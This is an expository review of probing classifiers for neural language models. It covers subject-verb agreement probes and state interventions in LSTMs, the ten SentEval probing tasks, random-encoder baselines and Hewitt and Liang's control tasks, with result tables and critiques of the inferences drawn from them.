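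The study concerned subject-verb agreement in English. A present-tense verb must match its subject in number, even when other nouns come between them. In a sentence that begins "The average of estimates of the 10 economists polled puts", the verb "puts" agrees with the singular noun "average" despite the plural nouns "estimates" and "economists", which linguists call attractors. To test a language model, researchers give it the sentence up to the verb and check whether it assigns a higher probability to "puts" than to "put".

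Giulianelli and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb. The label was the number of the main verb, singular or plural, and it applied to the state after every word of the sentence. They trained a separate probe for each of ten parts of the network: the hidden state, the memory cells and the three gates in both layers. They then tested the probes separately on sentences where the language model had preferred the right verb form and sentences where it had preferred the wrong one. These are average accuracies over all the words, in per cent:

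| Part of the LSTM | Model chose the right verb | Model chose the wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, hidden state | 74 | 57 |
| Layer 1, memory cells | 76 | 58 |
| Layer 2, hidden state | 90 | 62 |
| Layer 2, memory cells | 91 | 65 |

Grammatical number was easier to read from the second layer, and far easier in the sentences that the model got right. Accuracy on the second layer's gates was slightly lower, at 86 to 87% for those sentences. The probes performed above chance even before the subject appeared. Hupkes later attributed this to words such as "a", which can only introduce a singular noun.

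### The same information in different forms

In the arithmetic study, a single probe had to work at every step. Such a probe may do badly if the network changes how it stores a property, even though the property is always there. For instance, a network might mark "plural" with a high value in one unit when it reads the subject, then move the information to another unit.

Giulianelli and colleagues used a method from neuroscience to test whether the network stored number in the same form throughout the sentence. They trained a separate probe for each position between the subject and the verb, and tested every probe at all the other positions too. Every sentence had an attractor three words after the subject and the verb six words after the subject. If the form stayed the same, a probe trained at the subject would also work at the attractor.

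For sentences that the model got right, probes trained at the subject or at the verb did poorly elsewhere. Probes trained in between worked well at each other's positions, and the attractor reduced their performance only slightly. The probe trained one word after the attractor generalized best across positions. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the network has at least two ways of representing number, a short-lived one around the subject and a more stable one that lasts until the verb. A probe may therefore fail at one position only because it learned the representation used at another.

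For sentences that the network got wrong, the diagnostic classifier's accuracy was already lower at the subject and the word after it, before any attractor. After the attractor, it fell below chance. Giulianelli and colleagues inferred that much of the problem starts when the network encodes the subject, and that its states contain no number information after the attractor.

The second inference doesn't follow. With two possible answers, a probe with no information is right about half the time. A probe that reliably scores below that is picking up information that points to the wrong answer, and reversing its predictions would beat chance. The obvious explanation is that the network has replaced the subject's number with the attractor's. This would also explain the wrong verb, since the language model predicts the verb from the state just before it.

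The first inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Giulianelli and colleagues aimed for 100 sentences in each test set and accepted as few as 50. With sets of that size, chance alone can easily move an individual accuracy by five to seven percentage points. *Derivational Probing* (2025) applied the same idea to the layers of BERT, comparing how the model's representation of syntax develops in successful and failed cases of agreement.

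### Changing the state with a probe

The probes and the language model failed on the same sentences, but difficult sentences might cause both to fail even if the model did not use the information that the probes read. To test whether the model used it, Giulianelli and colleagues changed the model's states and observed the effect on its verb predictions.

Giulianelli and colleagues let the LSTM read a sentence up to its subject and then paused it. They used four probes, one for the hidden state and one for the memory cells of each layer, to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. They compared the predictions with the verb's correct number, changed the states slightly to reduce the probes' errors, and let the network read the rest of the sentence normally.

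The change is a gradient step on the probe's error, as in training, but it adjusts the state instead of the probe's weights. Suppose the probe is a logistic regression with weights **w**, and p is its estimated probability that the verb is plural. Let z be 1 if the correct verb is plural and 0 if it is singular. The usual error is −log of the probability the probe gives to the correct grammatical number.

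1. This error changes with the probe's weighted sum at a rate of p − z.
2. The weighted sum changes with the state **h** at a rate given by **w**, so the gradient of the error with respect to the state is (p − z)**w**.
3. Moving a distance η against the gradient gives the new state

**h**′ = **h** + η(z − p)**w**

Giulianelli and colleagues set η to 0.5. If the correct verb is plural and the probe gives plural a probability of 0.2, the formula adds 0.4**w** to the state. If the probability is already 0.95, the formula adds only 0.025**w**, so the state hardly changes.

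They tested the method on sentences from Gulordava and colleagues, 41 from a corpus and 369 nonsense variants of those. The variants replaced each content word with a random word of the same grammatical type, so the model could not rely on meaning or familiar word combinations.

| Sentences | Right verb without the change | Right verb with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| Nonsense | 70.7% | 75.6% |

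In one original sentence, beginning "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than the correct form, "suggests". After the change, "suggests" had the higher probability, because its own probability hardly moved while that of "suggest" fell considerably. The probabilities of the other words stayed almost the same. Giulianelli and colleagues also found no strong overall effect on a small collection of sentences.

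Probes also became more accurate at later words, sometimes improving more there than at the subject. Probes on the gates, which the experimenters had not changed directly, improved too. The network had evidently carried the new information forward and processed it as it normally would.

### What the experiment says about use

Giulianelli and colleagues took the higher accuracy as evidence that the probes had found features the LSTM uses, rather than accidental patterns in its many dimensions. That is a reasonable conclusion for this network and this property, because the change was based on the probe's weights and affected the choice of a verb several words later. None of the early studies of sentence vectors had included a comparable test.

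The size of the effect is less certain than the percentages suggest. There were only 41 original sentences, so the rise from 78.1 to 85.4% is a difference of three correct verbs, from 32 to 35. On the 369 nonsense sentences, 18 more verbs were correct. That sample is larger, but its sentences are not independent tests, because each original sentence has nine nonsense variants with the same structure.

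The experiment did not produce a language model that is better in practice, although the paper presents the result as an improvement. Someone must specify whether the correct verb is singular or plural before the method can change the state. With a new text, supplying that information would leave the model little to predict.

Even with this intervention, the model got six of the 41 original sentences wrong, along with about a quarter of the nonsense ones. The intervention may have been too small, the attractor may have overwritten the corrected number, or the model may rely partly on information the probes did not find.

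The result also does not fully confirm that the failures began at the subject. The network may have encoded some subjects correctly but too weakly for the information to persist past an attractor. Strengthening the signal at the subject would help in that case too. Measuring how much of the gain depends on the direction that the probe found would also require testing an equally large push in a direction unrelated to number.

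The experiment changed a property rather than removing it, so it showed that the network responds when its state moves in the probe's direction, but not how much the network normally depends on that direction. Hupkes reported an experiment closer to removal, in which researchers switched off individual units in the same LSTM. They found that number over long distances depended mainly on two units, one for singular and one for plural. This agrees with the finding that the model uses number, but later removal experiments did not find that models used some of the properties that probes could read.

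Other researchers have since changed number information in transformers. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) used linear probes to alter BERT's vectors, and stronger changes had larger effects on the accuracy of its verbs. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports that flipping the states of six language models, with 124 million to 32 billion weights, to the opposite side of an axis for number inverted their agreement. This method does not require knowing the correct verb. Giulianelli and colleagues had only pushed states towards the correct number, whereas a flip can also turn a correct choice of verb into a wrong one.

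## Ten probing tasks for sentence encoders, 2018

Researchers used diagnostic classifiers to test a hypothesis about one kind of network at a time. To compare many encoders, they needed a fixed set of tasks that worked with any sentence embedding. In May 2018, Conneau and colleagues published a set of ten, with data and software. They introduced the name "probing task" for what Adi and colleagues had called an auxiliary prediction task.

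### Four rules and ten tasks

Conneau and colleagues set four requirements for their tasks. The probe's only input had to be a single sentence embedding, whereas Adi and colleagues had also given their probes word vectors, which alone can reveal a good deal about word order. Each task needed enough labelled sentences to train a multilayer probe, in case an encoder stored the property non-linearly. Each task also had to control for irrelevant cues, such as particular words or sentence length. Together, the tasks had to cover a wide range of properties, from which words a sentence contains to whether it makes sense.

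The sentences come from novels and have 5 to 28 words. An automatic parser supplied the grammatical labels. Each of the ten tasks has 100,000 training sentences. Some of the examples below come from a list in *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks* (Perone, Silveira and Paula, 2018). The last two columns give percentages.

| Task | What the probe predicts | Example and answer | Majority baseline | Estimated ceiling |
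|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | which of six length ranges | "I can't wait to show you and Mr. Taylor": 9–12 | 20.0 | 100 |
| Word content | which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | "She eyed him skeptically": "eyed" | 0.5 | 100 |
| Swapped words (bigram shift) | whether two neighbouring words have changed places | "This is my Eve Christmas": yes | 50.0 | 98.0 |
| Tree depth | levels in the parse tree, from 5 to 12 | "The leaves were in various of stages of life": 10 | 17.9 | 84.0 |
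| Top constituents | which of 20 phrase sequences | "Did he buy anything from Troy?": verb, noun phrase, verb phrase | 5.0 | 84.0 |
| Tense | past or present main verb | "He closed the door": past | 50.0 | 85.0 |
| Subject number | singular or plural subject of the main clause | "this vacation would have to be it": singular | 50.0 | 88.0 |
| Object number | singular or plural object of the main clause | "He received the 200 points": plural | 50.0 | 86.5 |
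| Odd word (semantic odd man out) | whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful": yes | 50.0 | 81.2 |
| Clause order (coordination inversion) | whether two joined clauses have changed places | "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories": yes | 50.0 | 85.0 |

Conneau and colleagues called the first two tasks surface tasks, the next three syntactic and the last five semantic, and acknowledged that the line between syntactic and semantic was somewhat arbitrary. They described the classes in each task as equally common, but the majority baselines show that this was only roughly true. The task with six length ranges had a baseline of 20%, whereas equally common ranges would give 16.7%.

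Most of the controls worked. Long sentences usually have deep parse trees, so Conneau and colleagues chose sentences in which length and depth were nearly unrelated. A classifier given only the length then scored 18.1% on the tree depth task, almost the same as the baseline. In the tense and number tasks, no target word form appears in both the training and the test sentences.

In the odd-word task, the replacement word forms pairs with its neighbours that are about as common as the original pairs. A simple classifier that used only words and word pairs got 39.9% right, which Conneau and colleagues took as confirmation that word pairs do not reveal the answer. But with two possible answers and 10,000 test sentences, a score that far below 50% means the cues reliably pointed to the wrong answer. This is probably because no word is used as a replacement in both the training and test sentences.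 A classifier can learn in training that "spoonful" indicates a changed sentence, but in the test set "spoonful" occurs only as part of the original text.

The ceilings are rough estimates. For the five tasks that depend on the parser, one author checked 200 sentences per task, and the ceiling is the share that the parser had labelled correctly. For the three tasks with altered sentences, crowd workers judged whether 1,000 sentences were acceptable, because an altered sentence can still be acceptable. For example, replacing "cork" with "onion" produced "He pulled out the large round onion", which is no stranger than the original. Excluding unreliable workers left the odd-word task with an average of only 2.5 judgments per sentence.

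### Twenty-four encoders

Conneau and colleagues tested three encoder designs. Two use a BiLSTM, a pair of LSTMs that read the sentence in opposite directions and produce a joint state for each word. BiLSTM-last uses the last state as the sentence embedding, while BiLSTM-max takes each unit's largest value across the sentence. The third is a gated convolutional network, which slides small sets of weights along the sentence and also takes the largest values. All three used the same fixed word vectors from fastText, a successor to word2vec.

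They trained each design separately on each of seven tasks. Three were translation from English into French, German and Finnish. The other four were copying the input (the autoencoder), writing out the sentence's parse tree, predicting the next sentence (as in skip-thought), and natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An eighth version of each design kept its random starting weights.

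The probe had one hidden layer of 50 to 200 units, except on word content, where logistic regression worked better. On the other tasks, logistic regression came close to the multilayer probe. For the BiLSTM-max trained on French, the hidden layer added more than three percentage points only on tree depth, odd-word detection and clause order.

The table gives accuracies for averaged fastText vectors and for five versions of BiLSTM-max, in per cent.

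| Task | Averaged vectors | Untrained | Auto-encoder | French translation | Parse trees | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 66.6 | 73.3 | 99.1 | 80.1 | 93.3 | 71.7 |
| Word content | 91.6 | 88.8 | 17.5 | 58.3 | 10.3 | 87.3 |
| Swapped words | 50.8 | 70.6 | 71.9 | 73.7 | 82.1 | 65.1 |
| Tree depth | 37.1 | 46.2 | 45.5 | 51.7 | 63.8 | 41.6 |
| Top constituents | 68.1 | 71.8 | 74.9 | 81.9 | 89.6 | 70.5 |
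| Tense | 89.1 | 89.2 | 86.4 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 86.7 |
| Subject number | 82.1 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 90.3 | 95.1 | 80.7 |
| Object number | 79.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 89.1 | 95.1 | 80.3 |
| Odd word | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 62.1 |
| Clause order | 54.8 | 68.3 | 71.7 | 75.4 | 71.9 | 66.8 |

### How an average can reveal the main verb's tense

Averaged word vectors scored 89.1% on tense, almost as much as the translation encoder, although an average cannot show which verb is the main one. The probe can't have memorised the main verbs, since their forms differ between training and test sentences. Conneau and colleagues attributed the score to redundancy in natural language. Word vectors carry information about tense, so their average indicates the most common tense in the sentence. In 95.2% of the test sentences, this is also the tense of the main verb. In "She smiled when he walked in", for example,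 the main verb "smiled" and the other verb "walked" are both in the past tense.

The number tasks have the same weakness to a smaller degree. The subject's grammatical number is the most common one in the sentence in 75.9% of cases, and the object's in 78.7%. Averaged vectors scored above 75.9% on subject number, so the probe must also have used other cues. It may have used the verb, because "was" and "were" agree with the subject. For the top constituents task, Conneau and colleagues suggested question words and auxiliary verbs as cues, since these are typical of certain sentence patterns.

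These percentages also help show what the better encoders add. Even if the probe on the French translation encoder was right in all of the 75.9% of sentences where the subject's number is also the most common number, it must have been right in at least 60% of the remaining sentences to reach 90.3% overall. In those sentences, the most common number is the wrong answer. For averaged vectors, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 26%. The translation encoder's vectors therefore probably contain more specific information about the subject. For tense, such exceptions make up less than 5% of the sentences, so overall accuracy is weak evidence of whether an encoder can identify the main verb.

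### Scores above the ceiling

The encoder trained to generate parse trees scored 95.1% on subject number, above the estimated ceiling of 88%. Conneau and colleagues had used the same parser to make the encoder's training data and to label the probing tasks. They concluded that the encoder had learned to reproduce the parser's errors, and that its high scores on the parser-labelled tasks were probably an artifact. When the parser mistook a plural subject for a singular one, the encoder's vector tended to contain the same mistake, and the probe's wrong answer was marked correct because it matched the parser's label.

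However, a score above the ceiling does not by itself prove this. Averaged vectors, which were made without a parser, also beat the 85% ceiling on tense. With only 200 checked sentences, each of these ceilings could be off by about five points in either direction. That could account for the averaged vectors' excess on tense, but not the parse-tree encoder's excess on subject and object number. The probe was also trained on 100,000 of the parser's labels, so it could have learned some of the parser's regular errors regardless of the encoder.

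### Good scores without training

The untrained BiLSTM-max did better than averaged vectors on every task except word content. Part of the reason is that a recurrent network with random weights still mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours in an order-dependent way, so swapping two words changes the result. Conneau and colleagues thought this could not explain its 73.3% on the odd-word task, because the replaced word can be anywhere in the sentence. They concluded that the design "must encode priors that are intrinsically good for sentence representations".

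The odd-word score is open to doubt. Seven of the eight BiLSTM-max encoders scored between 73.2 and 73.6%, whether they had been trained to translate, copy or parse, or not trained at all. The BiLSTM-last encoders, which differ from these only in how they combine the states, all scored between 49.6 and 55.6%. Such uniform results look more like the effect of a shared cue than of knowledge about which words fit together. In a comparison with human judgments, the untrained encoder classed 83% of the sentences as altered, when 52% were. It was therefore right on at most 69% of that sample, the 52% that were altered plus the 17% it classed as unaltered.

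The score did not recur either. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) got 49.7% on the same task with an untrained BiLSTM. They also traced some inflated scores on downstream tasks to software that included padding when max-pooling, but did not check whether this affected the odd-word task.

### The autoencoder's missing words

The probe on the BiLSTM-max autoencoder picked the right word out of 1,000 for only 17.5% of the sentences, compared with 88.8% on the same network before training. Probes on the other two autoencoders scored at most 23.3%. These low scores are surprising because an autoencoder has to reproduce its input, so its vector should contain every word of the sentence.

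If a decoder can reconstruct a sentence from its vector, the vector must determine which words the sentence contains, even if a probe does badly at identifying them. Alain and Bengio had shown something similar with a random network whose last layer preserved almost all the information in the input but was useless to a linear classifier. Conneau and colleagues suggested that the autoencoder stored the words in too complex a way for their multilayer probe to extract easily. The word-content scores come from logistic regression, not the multilayer probe, which did even worse.

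The probe also had less training data than the decoder, which trained together with the encoder on a much larger collection of sentences. The probe had 100,000 sentences for 1,000 words, or about 100 examples of each word. Because a decoder has to produce words in the right order, the encoder may represent "eyed" differently as the second word of a sentence than as the tenth. The probe would then have to learn each version from only a few examples.

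Some of the words may really have been missing. Conneau and colleagues reported how well the other encoders did on their training tasks, but gave no score for the autoencoder's copying. They also trained the autoencoder on European Parliament debates and probed it on sentences from novels, so it may not have been able to reproduce a sentence like "She eyed him skeptically". But the difference in text can't be the main cause, because the translation encoders of the same design learned from the same debates and scored 56 to 58%.

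The encoder trained on parse trees scored even lower on word content, at 10.3%. It had to output only grammatical labels and brackets, which did not require distinguishing "eyed" from "watched", and its training may well have removed the difference. The parse-tree encoder probably scored low because it had lost the information, and the autoencoder because it held the information in a form the classifier could not easily use, but these causes cannot be told apart from the scores alone. Adi and colleagues had allowed for both explanations when a prediction failed, and the autoencoder's result supports their caution.

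The autoencoder scored 68.3% on film reviews, compared with 78.2% for averaged vectors and 75.6% for the untrained encoder. Hill and colleagues had found a similar gap for their autoencoder. The low word-content score could mean that such a network loses the words that express an opinion, or only that it makes them hard to extract from the vectors. The second is more likely because the network is trained to copy its input. Both problems are equally bad for someone who wants to train a simple classifier on the vectors.

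An encoder's design affects its probing results, as does its training task. All three designs learned natural language inference about equally well, with accuracies of 83.5 to 85.3%, but their word-content scores were 87.3% for BiLSTM-max, 47.3% for BiLSTM-last and 29.2% for the convolutional network.

### Probing scores and downstream scores

Conneau and colleagues then examined how performance on the probing tasks correlated with performance on downstream tasks. Across more than forty embeddings, word content correlated positively with all the downstream tasks, and sentence length correlated negatively with most of them. After word content, the odd-word and clause-order tasks had the most positive correlations.

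They concluded that the downstream tasks of the time required little abstract knowledge, and that an encoder could do well on them by "just relying on the *words*" in a sentence. This would also explain why the encoders trained on inference did best on downstream tasks overall, while the translation encoders did better on most probing tasks. They suggested that an encoder that discards sentence length has more capacity for interesting properties. Consistent with this, accuracy on length fell as the translation encoders trained, while accuracy on word content kept rising.

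Correlations of this kind can depend heavily on a few unusual encoders. Among the eight BiLSTM-max encoders, the rank correlation between word content and film reviews is 0.42. Removing the autoencoder and the parse-tree encoder changes it to −0.41, and changes the correlation between sentence length and film reviews from −0.79 to −0.54. Six encoders and one task are far too few to overturn a result from more than forty embeddings, but they suggest that an encoder does badly on downstream tasks when words are very hard to recover from its embeddings, and that beyond some point, making them easier to recover may not help.

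Newer encoders broke both patterns within weeks. In June 2018, Perone and colleagues ran the ten tasks on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs that gives a word different vectors in different contexts. Its averaged vectors scored highest of all the encoders tested on sentence length, at 89.3%, and on five of nine downstream classification tasks. A method that joins several kinds of averages into one long vector scored highest on word content, at 98.9%, but ELMo and others beat it on most of the classification tasks. The more powerful version of Google's Universal Sentence Encoder scored only 54.2% on word content but led on almost all the tests of similarity in meaning.

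### Sentences generated to remove the cues

Conneau and colleagues controlled for some cues, but their sentences still came from novels and had the redundancy of ordinary writing. In *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) instead generated sentences to test whether an embedding records who did what to whom, as in their small experiment of 2016. They cited the 70% that Adi and colleagues had scored on word order with averaged vectors, which discard word order, as an example of how cues in natural text can raise test scores.

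Their program took a description of an event, such as a professor helping a student, and produced sentences about it in many forms. Some were active and some passive, and others put the event in a relative clause, as in "the student that the professor helped was sleeping". All the nouns referred to people, and every verb made sense with any of them, so the word meanings gave no clue about who helped whom.

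In the semantic-role task, the probe received a sentence embedding, a noun and a verb, and predicted whether the noun named the one performing the action. The noun-verb pairs in the test set never appeared in training. In the negation task, the probe predicted whether a given verb was negated. A typical sentence was "the professor is not actually helping the student who is totally sleeping". The adverbs kept "not" from always standing next to its verb, and the test sentences used adverbs that were absent from training.

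Ettinger and colleagues also required averaged word vectors to score at chance on every task that depends on word order. If averages did better, the data contained a cue, and they would change the data. They tested the skip-thought encoder, an autoencoder from Hill and colleagues that had learned to restore sentences from damaged versions, and InferSent, a BiLSTM-max encoder trained on inference. These are accuracies in per cent:

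| Encoder | One verb present? | Noun and verb both present? | Noun before verb? | Noun performs the action? | Verb negated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 100.0 | 97.1 | 55.0 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| InferSent | 100.0 | 70.1 | 86.4 | 50.1 | 97.2 |
| Autoencoder | 100.0 | 79.8 | 92.9 | 63.7 | 99.0 |
| Skip-thought, one direction | 100.0 | 88.1 | 93.2 | 62.3 | 96.6 |
| Skip-thought, both directions | 96.6 | 79.4 | 88.7 | 63.2 | 74.7 |

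The probes could usually tell which word came first, but not who performed the action. In the 2016 experiment, a probe on skip-thought vectors had scored 91% on a similar question about simple active and passive sentences. With more varied sentences and unseen pairs, the skip-thought probe scored about 63%, and the InferSent probe scored at chance. This supports the suspicion that much of the 2016 score came from a simple word-order rule.

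Negation was much easier. Ettinger and colleagues thought that the encoders had learned to link "not" to the next verb, which is a useful rule but not a full treatment of negation. That rule would also help explain why the skip-thought encoder that reads in both directions did worse, since half of its vector comes from reading the sentence backwards, where the verb comes before "not".

Low scores need as much caution here as they did with the autoencoder of Conneau and colleagues. The probe had a hidden layer as wide as its input, more than 2,400 units, but only 4,000 training examples, so it may have missed information it would have found with more data. The autoencoder in this study scored 100% when the probe had to say whether a given verb was present, with a vocabulary of only 14 nouns and verbs. The autoencoders of Conneau and colleagues scored 17 to 23% when the probe had to choose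 among 1,000 words. The networks and their training text also differed, but the form of the question probably explains much of the gap.

### The ten tasks as a benchmark

The ten tasks became part of SentEval, a toolkit for testing sentence embeddings, and researchers soon applied them to new models. In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) ran all ten on each of BERT's 12 layers. They represented each sentence by the vector of a special marker at the start of the input, and reported that BERT encoded surface properties in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top.

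Their figures clearly support the first part. Accuracy on sentence length peaked at 96.2% in layer 3 and fell to 69.5% in layer 12. The division between syntax and meaning is much less clear. Scores on the three syntactic tasks peaked in layers 6, 7 and 9, as did scores on four of the five semantic tasks. The fifth, the odd-word task, peaked at 65.2% in the top layer, layer 12.

The tasks were still in use in 2026. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) translated four of them into French and Chinese. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) applied several to the layers of large language models.

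In October 2026, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2026), in *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour*, reported scores on eight of the tasks for two widely used embedding models, SBERT and SimCSE. Both learned to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. The comparison also included averages of the word vectors inside Llama, a large language model. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

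| Task | Averaged GloVe | Skip-thought | SimCSE | SBERT | Averaged Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 59.4 | 86.0 | 58.7 | 60.4 | 77.7 |
| Top constituents | 65.5 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 63.0 | 82.2 |
| Tense | 84.3 | 90.1 | 86.8 | 87.3 | 85.5 |
| Subject number | 78.2 | 86.1 | 81.6 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| Word content | 86.7 | 79.6 | 60.8 | 66.2 | 55.6 |
| Average of seven tasks, without word content | 64.5 | 77.4 | 64.5 | 65.3 | 76.2 |

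On average, SBERT and SimCSE did about as well as GloVe vectors from 2014 and much worse than skip-thought from 2015. This does not make them worse embeddings, because a model that has to place paraphrases close together gains little from recording a sentence's length or the phrases it consists of. Paraphrases often differ in both.

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher treated word content as an outlier and left it out of the average, because newer models do badly on it and its 1,000 classes make it easy for a probe to overfit. In 2018, word content was the only probing task that correlated with every downstream task. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher's own network, which combines word vectors by following the sentence's parse tree, had averages of 81 to 82%, higher than all the other models. It was trained partly to reproduce the text of each phrase, as in an autoencoder, but it too did badly on word content.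 With GloVe vectors as input it scored 44.4%, while a plain average of the same vectors scored 86.7%.

That comparison does not include larger and more recent embedding models. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) used a different test on two of them, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a KaLM model with 12 billion weights. They checked whether a sentence's vector was closer to that of a paraphrase than to that of a third sentence with almost the same words but another meaning. Both models almost always passed when the third sentence named a different person or thing, but they often failed when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom. Shared words therefore still strongly affect vectors meant to represent meaning.

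Rizwan and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify each input word from its vector at every layer of these and other language models. The probes did worst in the middle layers, which were also where shared words most often caused errors in comparing meanings. As with the 2018 autoencoder, words could still affect the vectors even when a probe had difficulty identifying them.

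## What else can produce a high score, 2018 to 2020

An untrained BiLSTM-max encoder did almost as well on Conneau and colleagues' tense task as one trained on French translation, so training added almost nothing to the score. From 2018 on, several groups tried to find out what else can make a probe succeed.

### Tagging with random weights

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained recurrent encoders of similar size on the same news text for four tasks: language modelling, translation into German, skip-thought and copying. They left a fifth encoder untrained, with random word vectors, so that it had no knowledge of language.

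The probe used each word's state to predict the word's part of speech, from 45 tags, and its supertag, from 1,327. A supertag is a finer label that specifies how a word combines with others. For example, a verb that needs a subject on its left and an object on its right has a different supertag from a verb that needs only a subject. The probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and each task had about 50,000 sentences of data.

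Zhang and Bowman also repeated the experiment with only 10% and 1% of the probe's training sentences. The table gives percentage accuracies for the first layer of the untrained encoder and of the language model trained on 63 million sentences.

| Task and share of probe training data | Per-word baseline | Untrained | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
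| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertag, 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| Supertag, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertag, 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

When the classifier was trained on all the available data, the untrained encoder was only three points behind the language model on part of speech. On supertags it scored slightly higher than a left-to-right language model trained on the same 63 million sentences. The untrained encoder read in both directions, and a supertag often depends on what follows the word.

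Even an encoder with random weights mixes information about neighbouring words into each word's vector, so Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe memorised which mixtures went with which tags. Memorising them takes many examples, which would explain why the untrained encoder fell below the baseline when the probe had only 1% of the data, while the language model lost just two points on part-of-speech tagging.

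To test this, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from an encoder's state, choosing among about 1,000 words. Probes did better on the untrained encoder than on any trained one. The trained encoders therefore gave a probe less information about neighbouring words to use for memorising, yet the best of them produced higher tagging scores. Zhang and Bowman concluded that these encoders do represent syntax. Their argument is good, but it applies only to the part of the tagging score above the untrained encoder's.

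These results also cast doubt on Belinkov and colleagues' suggestion that the lower layers of translation encoders specialise in word structure. In the untrained encoder, too, the first layer gave higher part-of-speech accuracy than the second (93.7% against 90.5%). At least some of the difference between layers must therefore come from stacking one LSTM on another rather than from training.

### How much training adds to good word vectors

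Unlike Zhang and Bowman's untrained encoder, the one Conneau and colleagues used had trained word vectors. Wieting and Kiela studied this kind of encoder to find out how much good word vectors could achieve on their own. Their simplest encoder multiplied each 300-dimensional word vector by a random matrix to produce a 4,096-dimensional vector, then pooled the results, for example by averaging them. Their other two encoders were an untrained BiLSTM and an echo state network, a recurrent network whose random weights are scaled so that the influence of earlier words fades.

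Wieting and Kiela compared random encoders with trained ones on ten downstream tasks. On average, the best random encoder scored 1.7 points lower than InferSent, which was trained on natural language inference, and 0.4 points higher than skip-thought. They warned that the comparison was unfair to skip-thought because it used older word vectors.

InferSent and the untrained BiLSTM had nearly the same design and the same kind of word vectors, so their scores on the ten probing tasks are more informative. These are accuracies on seven of the tasks, in per cent.

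| Task | Averaged vectors | Untrained BiLSTM | InferSent | Skip-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 60.5 | 72.8 | 80.6 | 79.9 |
| Word content | 87.5 | 94.1 | 93.5 | 79.9 |
| Swapped words | 50.0 | 55.2 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
| Top constituents | 62.7 | 76.2 | 78.2 | 82.1 |
| Tense | 83.7 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| Subject number | 78.0 | 84.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Clause order | 53.8 | 63.1 | 65.8 | 68.9 |

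Training on inference added 0.2 points on tense and 0.8 on subject number. An average of the word vectors achieves most of InferSent's 86.8% on tense, so that score alone doesn't show that learning about inference taught the network about tense. Skip-thought's advantage was largest on swapped words, where it beat the untrained BiLSTM by 14 points and the echo state network by 6.5. Wieting and Kiela concluded that training helps mainly with word order, which separate word vectors cannot encode.

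More dimensions can also raise a score. The untrained random projection to 4,096 dimensions scored 97.1% on word content, almost ten points more than the 300-dimensional average. Wieting and Kiela cited Cover's 1965 theorem that points are more likely to be linearly separable after a non-linear mapping into a space with many more dimensions. The random layers on MNIST had benefited in the same way. A larger vector also gives a linear probe more weights to adjust. Wieting and Kiela therefore recommended comparing an encoder with a random one of the same size, since a plain average is too easy to beat.

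### A task that only memory can solve

Testing a probe on an untrained encoder shows how well it can score without the encoder's training, but not how much of a score comes from the probe and how much from the vectors. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tried to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang pointed out that a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from a vector that preserves everything about the input.

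They gave the probe a second task with the same words and the same set of labels, but with labels that have nothing to do with language. For part of speech, one builds such a control task as follows:

1. Draw a random tag for each word in the vocabulary. Common tags come up more often, as in the real data.
2. Go through the text and give every occurrence of a word the tag drawn for it, whatever the sentence.
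3. Train a probe of the same kind, on the same vectors, to predict these tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task.

The difference is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Here is an invented example with two short sentences, "They run daily" and "The run ended".

| Word | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|
| They | pronoun | noun |
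| run | verb | adverb |
| daily | adverb | noun |
| The | determiner | verb |
| run | noun | adverb |
| ended | verb | determiner |

The real tag of "run" depends on the sentence, but its control tag is always "adverb". Grammatical information doesn't help predict control tags, so the probe has to identify "run" from its vector and memorise its control tag. It can only guess for words absent from the training data. Suppose 950 of 1,000 test words occurred in training and one guess in ten is right. The best possible accuracy on the control task is then 95.5%, from 950 memorised words and five correct guesses.

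If a probe gets 970 of those words right on the real task and 700 on the control task, its selectivity is 27 points. A second probe that gets 970 and 930 right has a selectivity of four points. Both are equally accurate on the real task, but the second probe's control score shows that it can memorise a tag for almost every word, so its 97% is weaker evidence that the vectors represent parts of speech.

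Hewitt and Liang found a difference of about this size between real probes. They used the first LSTM layer of ELMo and tagged newspaper text. Selectivity is in percentage points, and the other figures are percentages.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
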